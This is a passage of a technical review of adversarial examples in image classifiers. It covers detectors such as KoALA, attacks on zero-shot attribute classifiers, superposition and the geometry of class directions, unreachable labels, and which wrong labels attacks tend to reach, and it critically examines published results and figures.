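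The theorem also does not imply that every wrong label is reachable. A chain of images from a cat to a truck must cross a label boundary, but it may cross from "cat" to "dog" and later from "dog" to "truck". If images labelled "dog" always lie between the two, cat images may have no Doppelgängers labelled "truck". Some confusions are unavoidable, but the classifier's designer has some choice over which ones.

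Kamberov also connects safety with accuracy, assuming that a safe classifier defines the correct labels. Let $k$ be the largest ratio between the probability of an image's correct class and the probability of its set of lookalikes (the image together with its Doppelgängers). If a classifier recognises more than $1 - 1/k$ of every class, then every misclassified image has a Doppelgänger that the classifier labels differently. This is because the mistakes in a class have a lower total probability than the set of lookalikes of any image in that class.

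Suppose each class has a probability of 0.1 and each set of lookalikes has a probability of at least 0.001. Then $k$ is at most 100, and the result applies to a classifier that recognises more than 99% of every class. Any further gain in accuracy would remove mistakes of the kind that an invisible change can cause, so accuracy and robustness would not conflict. For real photographs, the lookalikes of one image are probably so rare that no classifier is accurate enough for the result to apply.

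### A detector that compares two measures

When an attacker has to change many features, detecting the attack might be easier than resisting it. Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, propose a detector that relies on the distance between labels in feature space. An encoder turns the image into a list $p$ of positive numbers that sum to 1, and each label has a prototype $c$ of the same form, such as the average list for its training images. The detector finds the nearest prototype in two ways.

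One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$KL(c\,\|\,p) = \sum_i c_i \log\frac{c_i}{p_i},$$

which Li and Shoukry use to pick up small changes spread over many features. The other, which they call $L_0$, counts the features whose difference from the prototype exceeds a fraction $\tau$ of the average difference. They use it to pick up large changes to a few features. If both measures choose the same label, the detector returns it. If they disagree, the detector reports an attack and gives no label.

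Suppose an image starts exactly at the cat prototype, and an attack moves it to the values in the first column.

| Feature | Attacked image | Cat prototype | Dog prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence | – | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| $L_0$ count, $\tau = 0.75$ | – | 1 | 2 |

The KL divergence gives the label dog, mainly because the first feature has almost vanished. The count still gives cat, because only that feature differs from the cat prototype by much more than the average. The two labels differ, so the detector reports an attack.

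The theorem behind the detector makes four assumptions:

- All features are positive and sum to 1.
- The perturbation of the features has a size of at most $\varepsilon$.
- No feature changes by more than 3/16 of its original value. (The attack in the example breaks this assumption.)
- Both measures choose the correct label for the original image.

If at least one feature differs between the correct and wrong prototypes by more than a threshold $\Gamma_i(\varepsilon)$, no perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can make both measures choose the wrong label.

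In the proof, the attacker must divide the perturbation size between two tasks. To change the result of the KL divergence, the perturbation must have a large enough component in the direction from the correct prototype to the wrong one. To change the count, it must alter some minimum number of features by a minimum amount. With a suitable $\tau$, changing the count uses so much of the perturbation size that too little remains to change the result of the KL divergence. The gap between the prototypes ensures that such a $\tau$ exists.

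However, that $\tau$ depends on the image and the wrong label, while the detector uses one default value, 0.75, for every image. The theorem shows that each attack can be caught at some setting, but not that a single setting catches every attack. The threshold also depends on the features of the original image, so a system that receives only the attacked image cannot check whether the guarantee applies.

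The condition requires a large gap in a single feature, so two labels with nearly everything in common can meet it if, for example, stripes strongly separate cat from tiger, as they might. Slight differences in every feature may not be enough. The theorem gives no guarantee when the prototypes are too close.

Li and Shoukry tested 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 5,000 from Tiny-ImageNet with CLIP, attacking each image with PGD. The detector made no errors on the images that met the theorem's conditions.

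| Model | Budget | Images meeting the conditions | Attacks handled, other images | False alarms or errors without attack, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2/255 | 67% | 42% | 16% |
| ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 59% | 45% | 13% |
| CLIP | 2/255 | 10% | 84% | 49% |
| CLIP | 4/255 | 11% | 80% | 50% |

The perfect result follows partly from the conditions themselves, because an image meets them only if both measures label it correctly before the attack. The detector also fails on about half of the other images even without an attack, so CLIP's higher rate on those images isn't evidence of a better defence.

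The study counts an attack as detected if the detector either raises an alarm or returns the correct label, so its headline figures are higher than its alarm rates. An extended version, KoALA+, adds a short identifying code to each prototype to push the labels apart, and also uses a third measure. By this definition, it detected 97% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255 and 88% on Tiny-ImageNet. (The paper's abstract gives 94% for Tiny-ImageNet, which matches a different version.) In a separate comparison that counted only alarms, KoALA+ flagged 71% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and 69% of Carlini-Wagner attacks.

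A high detection rate can result from a broken classifier. One three-measure version detected 94% of attacks on CLIP, and Li and Shoukry explain that the attacks had pushed images to places where each measure gave a nearly random label. Three nearly random labels seldom agree when there are many to choose from. An attacker who knows the detector would instead try to make all its measures give the same wrong label, and nothing rules that out for images outside the theorem's conditions.

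### Attacks on classifiers that predict attributes

Zero-shot classifiers use named attributes like those in the animal table. They predict an image's attributes and return the class whose attribute vector is closest in direction to the prediction. They can therefore recognise classes that were missing from their training images. For example, a classifier trained without zebra images can still return "zebra" for an image it predicts to be horse-like and striped.

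In *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025) attacked three such classifiers on three image collections: ReZSL (built on a convolutional network), PSVMA (built on a vision transformer) and ZeroMamba (built on a Mamba network).

| Collection | Classes in training | Unseen classes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2, animals | 40 | 10 | 85 |
| CUB, birds | 150 | 50 | 312 |
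| SUN, scenes | 645 | 72 | 102 |

When the classifier had to choose only among unseen classes, five steps of PGD reduced ReZSL's accuracy to zero on all three datasets, including AWA2, where it had been 68.0%.

The result was different when the classifier could choose among all classes. These classifiers are biased toward the classes they were trained on, so their designers subtract a fixed handicap from the score of every seen class. The table gives accuracy on AWA2 after five attack steps. In the last two rows, the experimenters reset the handicap after the attack to the value that worked best.

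| Attack | ReZSL, unseen (%) | ReZSL, seen (%) | PSVMA, unseen (%) | PSVMA, seen (%) | ZeroMamba, unseen (%) | ZeroMamba, seen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 84.8 | 69.9 | 84.4 | 63.8 | 85.4 |
| PGD, original handicap | 37.5 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| PGD, handicap reset | 31.5 | 35.9 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Bias attack, handicap reset | 5.9 | 3.2 | 14.1 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 11.4 |

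Plain PGD wiped out the accuracy of ReZSL and PSVMA on seen classes but left more than a third of the images from unseen classes correctly labelled. The handicap probably explains much of this difference. It lowers the score of every seen label, which makes those labels easier to overtake and also makes it harder for an attack to push an image into a seen class. The loss that PGD maximizes doesn't include the handicap, so the attack may raise a seen label above the correct unseen one, only for the handicap to lower it again.

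Peng and colleagues call the complete loss of seen-class accuracy a spurious success because a smaller handicap restores some of that accuracy. But a defender would have to know the images were under attack to choose that handicap, and the restored accuracy is still less than half the original.

The bias attack avoids the problem by targeting groups of labels rather than individual ones. It raises the average similarity to seen classes and lowers the average similarity to unseen ones, which moves images from the unseen group towards the seen group. No handicap restored much accuracy afterwards.

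Two further attacks target the attributes instead of the label. One changes the predicted attributes as much as possible. For PSVMA, ten steps of this attack raised the mean squared error of the attributes for unseen classes from 2.38 to 3.91 on AWA2, from 0.57 to 1.00 on CUB and from 1.74 to 3.25 on SUN. The paper describes the increase as three- to fourfold, but by these figures the error rose to only 1.6 to 1.9 times its original value.

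The other attack does the same while keeping the label unchanged. For ReZSL, five steps raised the error from 1.60 to 2.21 on AWA2, from 0.36 to 0.54 on CUB and from 1.09 to 1.45 on SUN. Five more steps made almost no difference on AWA2, presumably because larger changes would have altered the label. A person who reads the attributes as an explanation of the label would get a wrong explanation.

Shared attributes make this second attack easier. In the table of four animals, fur, four legs and a tail count equally for every label. An attacker can therefore falsify all three without changing which row is nearest, and a defence that protects only the label wouldn't detect this. Peng and colleagues argue that the two attribute attacks apply to any concept-based model. That would include concept bottleneck models, which compute named concepts and use only those to predict the label.

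The accuracies are averages over classes, so they don't show whether classes with more attributes in common are easier to confuse. Comparing datasets doesn't show this either, because the number of classes also differs, from 50 in AWA2 to 200 in CUB and 717 in SUN. Under plain PGD with the original handicap, ReZSL's accuracy on unseen classes was 37.5% on AWA2, 24.2% on CUB and 6.5% on SUN. A cleaner test would keep the number of classes fixed, vary only how many attributes they share, and measure how hard each attribute is to change.

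## Class directions that overlap inside the network

An ordinary image classifier has no table of named attributes, but all its labels still share the list of numbers that the final layer reads. If that list is $h$ and label $i$ has the direction $w_i$, the label's score is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h.$$

Some networks also add a constant $b_i$ to each score. If there are more labels than numbers in $h$, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so some must overlap.

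Superposition is the same situation for features in general, at any layer. Suppose that a network represents feature $i$ with strength $a_i$ along a direction $w_i$ of length 1, and adds these up to get $h$. Reading feature $j$ back out gives

$$w_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(w_j\cdot w_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that ordinary images never contain.

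### The best perturbation from one label to another

Stevinson and colleagues study this in an artificial task. Each input $x$ contains one number between 0 and 1 for each label, representing the evidence for that label, and the correct label is the one with the most evidence. The network computes $h = W_e x$, which has fewer dimensions than there are labels, and then scores the labels from $h$. The experimenters can work out the correct label for any altered input, so they count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

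To find the best perturbation from label $j$ to label $k$:

1. A perturbation $\delta$ moves $h$ by $W_e\delta$.
2. The score of $k$ minus the score of $j$ is $(w_k - w_j)\cdot h$, so it rises by $(w_k - w_j)\cdot W_e\delta$, which equals $\delta\cdot W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$.
3. Among perturbations of a given $L_2$ size, the one that points the same way as $W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$ makes this product largest. Therefore
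$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$
4. Each column of $W_e$ is the direction along which the network writes the evidence for one label. In the trained networks, this nearly matches the direction $w_i$ along which the final layer reads it. The evidence for label $i$ therefore changes in proportion to
$$|w_i\cdot(w_k - w_j)|.$$

The table gives these products for an attack from cat to dog when there is one other label, truck. All directions have length 1.

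| Arrangement | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three perpendicular | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Three in a plane, 120° apart | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Cat and dog perpendicular, truck halfway between | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Cat and dog perpendicular, truck 45° from cat and 135° from dog | −1 | +1 | −1.41 |

The attack doesn't change the evidence for truck when the directions are perpendicular, or when they are 120° apart and every pair overlaps. In both cases, evidence for truck affects the scores of cat and dog equally, as fur did in the earlier example. The last two rows come from an example by Stevinson and colleagues. Both have three labels in two dimensions, but in the last row the attack changes the evidence for truck more than the evidence for cat or dog.

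Overlap can be harmless. In the 120° arrangement, the gap between any two scores is always 1.5 times the gap in evidence, so the network is always right and has no adversarial examples in this task. Directions of equal length can all overlap equally only if the number of dimensions is at least one less than the number of labels. With fewer dimensions, the gap between some pair of scores must also depend on the evidence for a third label.

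Adversarial examples can arise with just four labels represented in two dimensions. Suppose the direction for cat points right, dog up, truck left and ship down. Evidence for truck then counts against cat, and evidence for ship counts against dog. The best attack from cat to dog raises the scores for dog and truck and lowers those for cat and ship, all by the same amount.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
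|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score before | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.90 | −0.70 |
| Evidence after | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Score after | 0.78 | 0.82 | −0.78 | −0.82 |

The network now returns dog, although cat still has the most evidence. Any perturbation with an $L_2$ size above 0.10 is enough for this attack. If the four class directions were perpendicular, the answer would change only when dog had more evidence than cat, which takes a size of at least 0.14.

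### When another label lies in between

The formula gives the fastest way to close the gap between two scores, which may not be the shortest way to reach a target class. Stevinson and colleagues note that if another class lies between the source and the target, a targeted attack also has to get past that class.

This happens if the attacker in the example wants the network to return truck. At the original input, $h$ is the point (0.9, 0.7), and the formula moves it straight left. Cat's score falls while dog's stays at 0.7, so the network returns dog once $h$ has moved 0.2. Truck's score passes cat's after $h$ has moved 0.9, but it doesn't pass dog's until $h$ has moved 1.6. A route that also lowers dog's score reaches truck after a distance of about 1.14.

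When two class directions have equal length, the distance $h$ must move to cross from one class to the other depends on the angle between them. If $h$ has length $r$ and points exactly along the source's direction, a target at an angle $\theta$ overtakes the source after $h$ moves by $r\sin(\theta/2)$. That is $0.5r$ for directions 60° apart and $0.87r$ for directions 120° apart. Labels with similar directions are therefore easier to confuse if the same perturbation size moves $h$ equally far in every direction, which may not be true in a deep network.

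### Labels that no input can receive

In the extreme case, some other label is always in the way. Let the directions be (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog, (−1, −1) for truck and (0.2, 0.2) for ship. The ship direction is a weighted average of the other three, and so is its score:

$$z_{\text{ship}} = 0.4\,z_{\text{cat}} + 0.4\,z_{\text{dog}} + 0.2\,z_{\text{truck}}.$$

Ship's score is a weighted average of the cat, dog and truck scores, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Ship therefore never has the highest score alone, and no image is classified as a ship, whatever the perturbation budget. The weighted averages of a set of directions form their convex hull, which here is the triangle with cat, dog and truck at its corners. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey proved in 2020 that a layer without added constants can never output a label whose direction lies inside the convex hull of the others.

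The network can return every label if all directions have the same length, because each label then scores highest when $h$ points along its own direction. Added constants can also let the network return a label that it otherwise never would. If ship's constant is 1 and the others are 0, the network returns ship when $h$ is zero.

Grivas and colleagues developed an exact test that allows for these constants. For each label $t$, it looks for a point $h$ that satisfies

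$$(w_i - w_t)\cdot h + (b_i - b_t) < 0 \quad\text{for every } i \ne t.$$

A linear program either finds such a point or proves that none exists. Because the program is slow, a quicker search ran first, starting from the direction of label $t$. Whenever another label has the highest score, the search reflects $h$ across the boundary between that label and $t$.

None of the seven language models tested had an unreachable word or word fragment. All 13 translation models that did came from one family of 32 models, which reduced the text to 512 numbers. Most of the unreachable outputs were single characters or noise, and only two were word stems. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) likewise finds no practical barrier of this kind, reporting that the limited rank of a language model's output layer restricts the probabilities the model can express but doesn't affect its top prediction.

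Neither study tested image classifiers, but Grivas and colleagues calculated that with random weights and 10,000 labels, no labels are expected to be unreachable beyond about 30 dimensions. An ImageNet classifier that scores 1,000 labels from 512 numbers is well above that threshold, though trained weights aren't random. A label that passes the test may still be unreachable from any image, because the earlier layers may never produce the required $h$.

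The limit matters more for multi-label classifiers, which can make certain combinations of labels impossible. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, use a 1965 theorem by Cover to count the possible combinations. With $m$ labels and $d \le m$ features, a layer without constants whose weights are in general position can output exactly

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{m-1}{i}$$

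of the $2^m$ combinations. For three labels and two features, that is six out of eight. They tested classifiers of hospital notes, medical abstracts and photographs, each with thousands of labels. With more than 200 features, the classifiers could output every combination in the test sets. With fewer, they couldn't output some of the correct answers. Using a fixed pattern of weights for $2K+1$ of the features guarantees that every combination of up to $K$ labels is possible. The gaps in an ordinary layer are no defence, because they can exclude correct answers as well as wrong ones.

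### Tests of the predicted perturbations

Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the predicted perturbations with those that PGD found in their artificial task. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two always pointed the same way.

| Labels | Dimensions | Similarity to prediction | Similarity for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
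| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The agreement was the same for the two larger networks when the experimenters added a simple nonlinearity to the output. However, PGD follows the gradient of the loss, and in a linear network with only one serious rival label, this gradient points exactly in the predicted direction. The similarities would be high even if no directions overlapped, so they confirm the derivation but don't show that overlap causes the errors.

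Changing the number of dimensions gave better evidence. When there were as many dimensions as labels, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget tested. The next table shows accuracy under attack as the number of labels per dimension grew.

| Dimensions | 1 label per dimension | 2 labels per dimension | 3 labels per dimension | 4 labels per dimension |
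|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Each step to the right also adds labels, which could make a classifier less robust for other reasons. But the number of labels can't explain the whole effect, because accuracy was 11.1% with eight labels in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten labels in five dimensions.

The same geometry can explain why an attack on one network works on another. If two networks have the same labels and one network's directions are a rotated copy of the other's, all the products $w_i\cdot(w_k - w_j)$ are the same, and so are the best perturbations. To vary the geometry, Stevinson and colleagues changed which kinds of evidence tended to occur together in the training data, then compared 45 pairs of networks in each condition.

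| Training data | Similarity of geometry, 6 labels in 2 dimensions | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each label independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Labels correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| All labels correlated in a cycle | 0.92 | 98% |

Transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the geometries converged. The data also changed, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of geometry, but the rotation argument predicts this pattern.

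### Overlap in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. For STL-10, a collection with few labelled photographs, they used a ResNet-50 instead. In one example, an attack that changed the model's label from truck to car also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score.

A test of whether the directions predict such side effects compares two numbers for every label other than the source and target. The first is the product $w_i\cdot(w_k - w_j)$, which depends only on the final layer. The second is how much the perturbation raises or lowers that label's score, estimated from the gradient with respect to the pixels. The table gives the average correlation between the two at a budget of 2/255.

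| Dimensions per label | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Part of this pattern follows from the geometry alone. When ten labels share two dimensions, two numbers determine how all ten scores change, so any movement that changes an image's classification from truck to car has fairly predictable effects on the other labels' scores. A fairer baseline would be random movements within the narrow layer that also change truck to car.

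The effect also occurs without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 that scored the ten labels from 384 numbers. Increasing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, confined most of the variation in $h$ to fewer dimensions. Between the weakest and strongest settings, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation fell from 29 to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that ordinary weight decay may create vulnerabilities, but these correlations describe the form of the attacks, not how often they succeed.

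Another of their tables casts doubt on how much the overlap contributes to vulnerability. They attacked the CIFAR-10 transformers at 2/255 to rule out that lower capacity alone makes narrow networks fragile. Average overlap here is the mean absolute cosine between two labels' directions.

| Dimensions | Average overlap | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
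| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Reducing the overlap by four-fifths barely improved accuracy under attack. The attack changed the classification of about 80% of the images that the network had classified correctly with two dimensions, and 85% with ten. Overlap in the final layer affects which other scores an attack changes, but most of the vulnerability in these networks must have some other source, which might include superposition in earlier layers.

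The directions reflect relations between labels. Networks trained from different random starts arranged them in much the same way, with cat close to dog, for example. The exception was a transformer pretrained on millions of other images and then trained on CIFAR-10. It made almost no mistakes, and its directions were roughly evenly spaced, with a different order in each training run. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that labels end up close together when the network has trouble telling them apart. If so, the directions in a more accurate classifier may reflect relations between labels less.

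### Features that are useful but fragile

An older account places the weakness in the images rather than in how a network stores features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, but that a small perturbation can reverse. For two labels, written $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes each image to make $y f$ as small as possible:

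$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on unaltered images, but an attacker can make that correlation negative on average by changing the images. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, so a network learns both robust and non-robust features.

Their main experiment tests whether attacks contain features that help with real images:

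1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose a wrong label, such as truck.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network returns "truck".
3. Save the result with the label "truck", though it still looks like a cat to a person.
4. Train a new network only on such images, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

With random targets, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, which made the visible features consistently misleading. The new network still classified 43.7% correctly, so it must have learned faint patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

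On this account, an attack from cat to truck adds faint features of trucks, and it transfers to other networks because they use the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also the most easily fooled by attacks computed on the original network.

### Where the accounts agree and what would separate them

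Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, perhaps the main one. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When fewer features were active at a time, the networks stored more of them and became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. Vulnerability also dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number.

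Their evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody can set the amount of superposition in them. Sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few active features, worked better on their adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks than on an ordinary one. This suggests that robust networks have less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of an ordinary network from 126 to 351.

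In both accounts, attacks exploit features the network uses for good reason, and networks trained on similar data share weaknesses. Gorton and Lewis accept the relabelling result but attribute it to perturbations that contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. The two accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to how easily an attacker can reverse the feature in the image, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the label.

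Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect the two. In the same kind of small network, he made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, which left fewer features to store and so less superposition. At two of those levels, ordinary training dropped none. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so the same proportional error in a strong feature adds 900 times as much to a squared-error loss. Adversarial training may have dropped the weak features because they contributed so little to the loss, rather than because they were fragile.

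An experimenter could distinguish between the accounts by keeping the images fixed and changing only how much the class directions overlap. If interference causes the errors, networks with perpendicular directions should resist attacks even when they use the same faint features. The transformers with wider final layers remained vulnerable, but they are only a partial test because a full test would also have to control the overlap in earlier layers.

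Transfer between networks can't show whether a perturbation works through a faint feature or through interference, because networks trained on the same images tend to share both their faint features and their geometry. Repeating the relabelling experiment on networks with deliberately different geometries would be more informative. A faint feature of trucks should help any network recognise trucks, but a perturbation that works only by interference should be of little use in training a network whose directions overlap differently.

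### Why superposition is sufficient but not necessary

The artificial task shows that superposition can be sufficient to create adversarial examples. On the same task, attacks succeeded when the network had too few dimensions and failed when it had enough. However, not every overlap creates an adversarial example, since the three directions 120° apart create none.

Overfitting can make a network vulnerable even when class directions don't overlap. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, after giving 10% of them the wrong label. The task has only two labels, and a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). But the network had also learned to fit the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test image.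 Training for only one pass through the data produced a robust network.

Nakkiran also showed that some attacks on CIFAR-10 don't depend on shared features. He searched for perturbations that made one network predict the target class while ten others kept the correct label. These worked on 98.6% of images but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A network trained on the perturbed images in the relabelling experiment had 2.5% accuracy on the original labels, compared with 23.7% for PGD. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that the result strengthens the link between such features and transfer.

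## How often attacks reach related and unrelated labels

If networks give related labels similar directions, attacks might reach related labels more often than unrelated ones. An attack matrix can show whether this happens, since each cell gives the success rate of attacks from one source label to one target label.

The same matrix cell means different things for targeted and untargeted attacks. Suppose an attacker could make a classifier label all of 100 cat photographs "dog" and 60 of them "truck". A matrix for targeted attacks would show 100% for dog and 60% for truck. An untargeted attack gives each photograph only one wrong label, so if dog is always easier to reach, the matrix would show 100% for dog and 0% for truck. A label with 0% in an untargeted matrix may therefore still be reachable.

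A cell's value can also be high for reasons unrelated to the pair of labels. In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Some source classes took more PGD steps to fool than others, and untargeted attacks produced some wrong labels much more often than others. The most frequent wrong labels also tended to be the ones whose own images were easy to attack. To tell whether cat and dog are especially easy to confuse, one has to compare their cell with the rest of its row and column.

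### Where untargeted attacks land on ImageNet

*Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that untargeted attacks on cat images usually get them classified as dogs, and that an ordinary network represents the two classes close together in its second-to-last layer. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues made a much larger count in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), starting with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They attacked one network, using either PGD with a perturbation limit of 38/255 or the Carlini-Wagner attack, and tested the altered images on the others.

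Ozbulak and colleagues aimed each attack at a chosen label. They call a transfer untargeted if the second network returns neither that label nor the correct one, so their results mostly describe which labels the second network returns when an attack fails to produce the chosen one.

Of the 289,244 examples that transferred, 71.1% were misclassified as one of the five labels the second network had ranked highest for the original photograph. (The paper's text also gives a count of 215,717, which would be 74.6%.) One of those five labels is correct, so a wrong label chosen at random would be among the other four 0.4% of the time.

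Many also stayed within the group of the original label. If a group has $n$ of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, a random wrong label falls in the same group with probability

$$\frac{n-1}{999}.$$

| Group | Labels | Errors within the group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | 522 | 89.3% | 52.2% |
| Organism | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
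| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Building | 14 | 19.3% | 1.3% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The figure for artifacts is high partly because more than half of all labels are artifacts, so over half of random errors would stay in that group too. The 51.3% for felines is stronger evidence that related labels are easier to reach, because it is more than 40 times the chance rate. For mechanisms, the attacks did hardly better than chance, perhaps because the objects in that group have little in common visually.

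The two attacks gave similar results. For example, the share for canines was 85.7% with PGD and 83.2% with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The chance rate assumes that all wrong labels are equally likely, but a few labels may be common errors for images of every kind. The PGD budget was also almost ten times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Ozbulak and colleagues chose the larger budget to get enough examples that transferred.

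Some researchers argue that mistaking one brown dog breed for another shouldn't count the same as misreading a road sign. An untargeted success rate on ImageNet counts each as one error, so it may exaggerate the danger.

### Blocks in adversarially trained networks

In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) compiled confusion matrices for untargeted attacks on adversarially trained networks, using six datasets. The $L_\infty$ budget was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.007 for ImageNet, and 0.031 (about 8/255) for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN (house numbers).

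All six matrices were roughly symmetric, so if many images of one class were misclassified as another, many were also misclassified in the reverse direction. The classes in such pairs usually looked alike or belonged to the same group. On SVHN, for instance, the network often confused 6 with 8, while on STL-10 almost no dogs were misclassified as trucks.

For CIFAR-10, Tian and colleagues give full counts for 1,000 cat photographs, which they attacked with a modified version of PGD.

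| Label returned | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Any of four vehicles | 42 | 97 |

Under attack, 13% of the wrong labels were vehicles, compared with the 44% expected if wrong labels were random. But vehicles already made up 14% of the errors on unaltered images. The attack produced about two and a half times as many errors, but the split between animals and vehicles changed little. A defender could have predicted most of this row from the network's errors on unaltered images.

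Tian and colleagues also tested whether attacked images would move to another wrong label if the easiest one were missing. In one experiment, an attack changed the labels of 200 cat images to "dog". After they removed all dogs from the training data and trained a new network, 119 of those 200 images were still classified as "cat" under attack. The attack didn't move these images to another wrong label, although the new network may also have learned to recognise cats better without dogs to confuse them with.

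*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) gives separate matrices for targeted and untargeted attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. The attacks used 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The targeted attacks aimed at each of the nine wrong labels.

Attacks succeeded mostly when the original and predicted labels were both animals or both vehicles, especially on the adversarially trained network. Under the untargeted attack on that network, success rates from vehicles to animals fell to almost zero. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained this way from 84.2% to 50.1%, so it was not weak overall.

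Those near-zero rates came from an attack that could stop at another vehicle label, so they don't show that a vehicle image can't be misclassified as an animal. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, targeting each label outside the correct group in turn moved more than twice as many images out of that group as an untargeted attack did.

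### Why the blocks appear

Bai and colleagues looked for the source of the pattern by removing the nonlinear parts of each network. This left a linear classifier with one weight vector per label, showing how each pixel affects that label's score. In adversarially trained networks, the cosine between the vectors was close to 1 for two animals or two vehicles and close to −1 for an animal and a vehicle. Ordinary networks didn't have this clear division.

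Similar vectors don't by themselves make a label easier to reach. In a linear classifier, the distance to a target is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is $c$, that length is

$$\sqrt{2-2c}.$$

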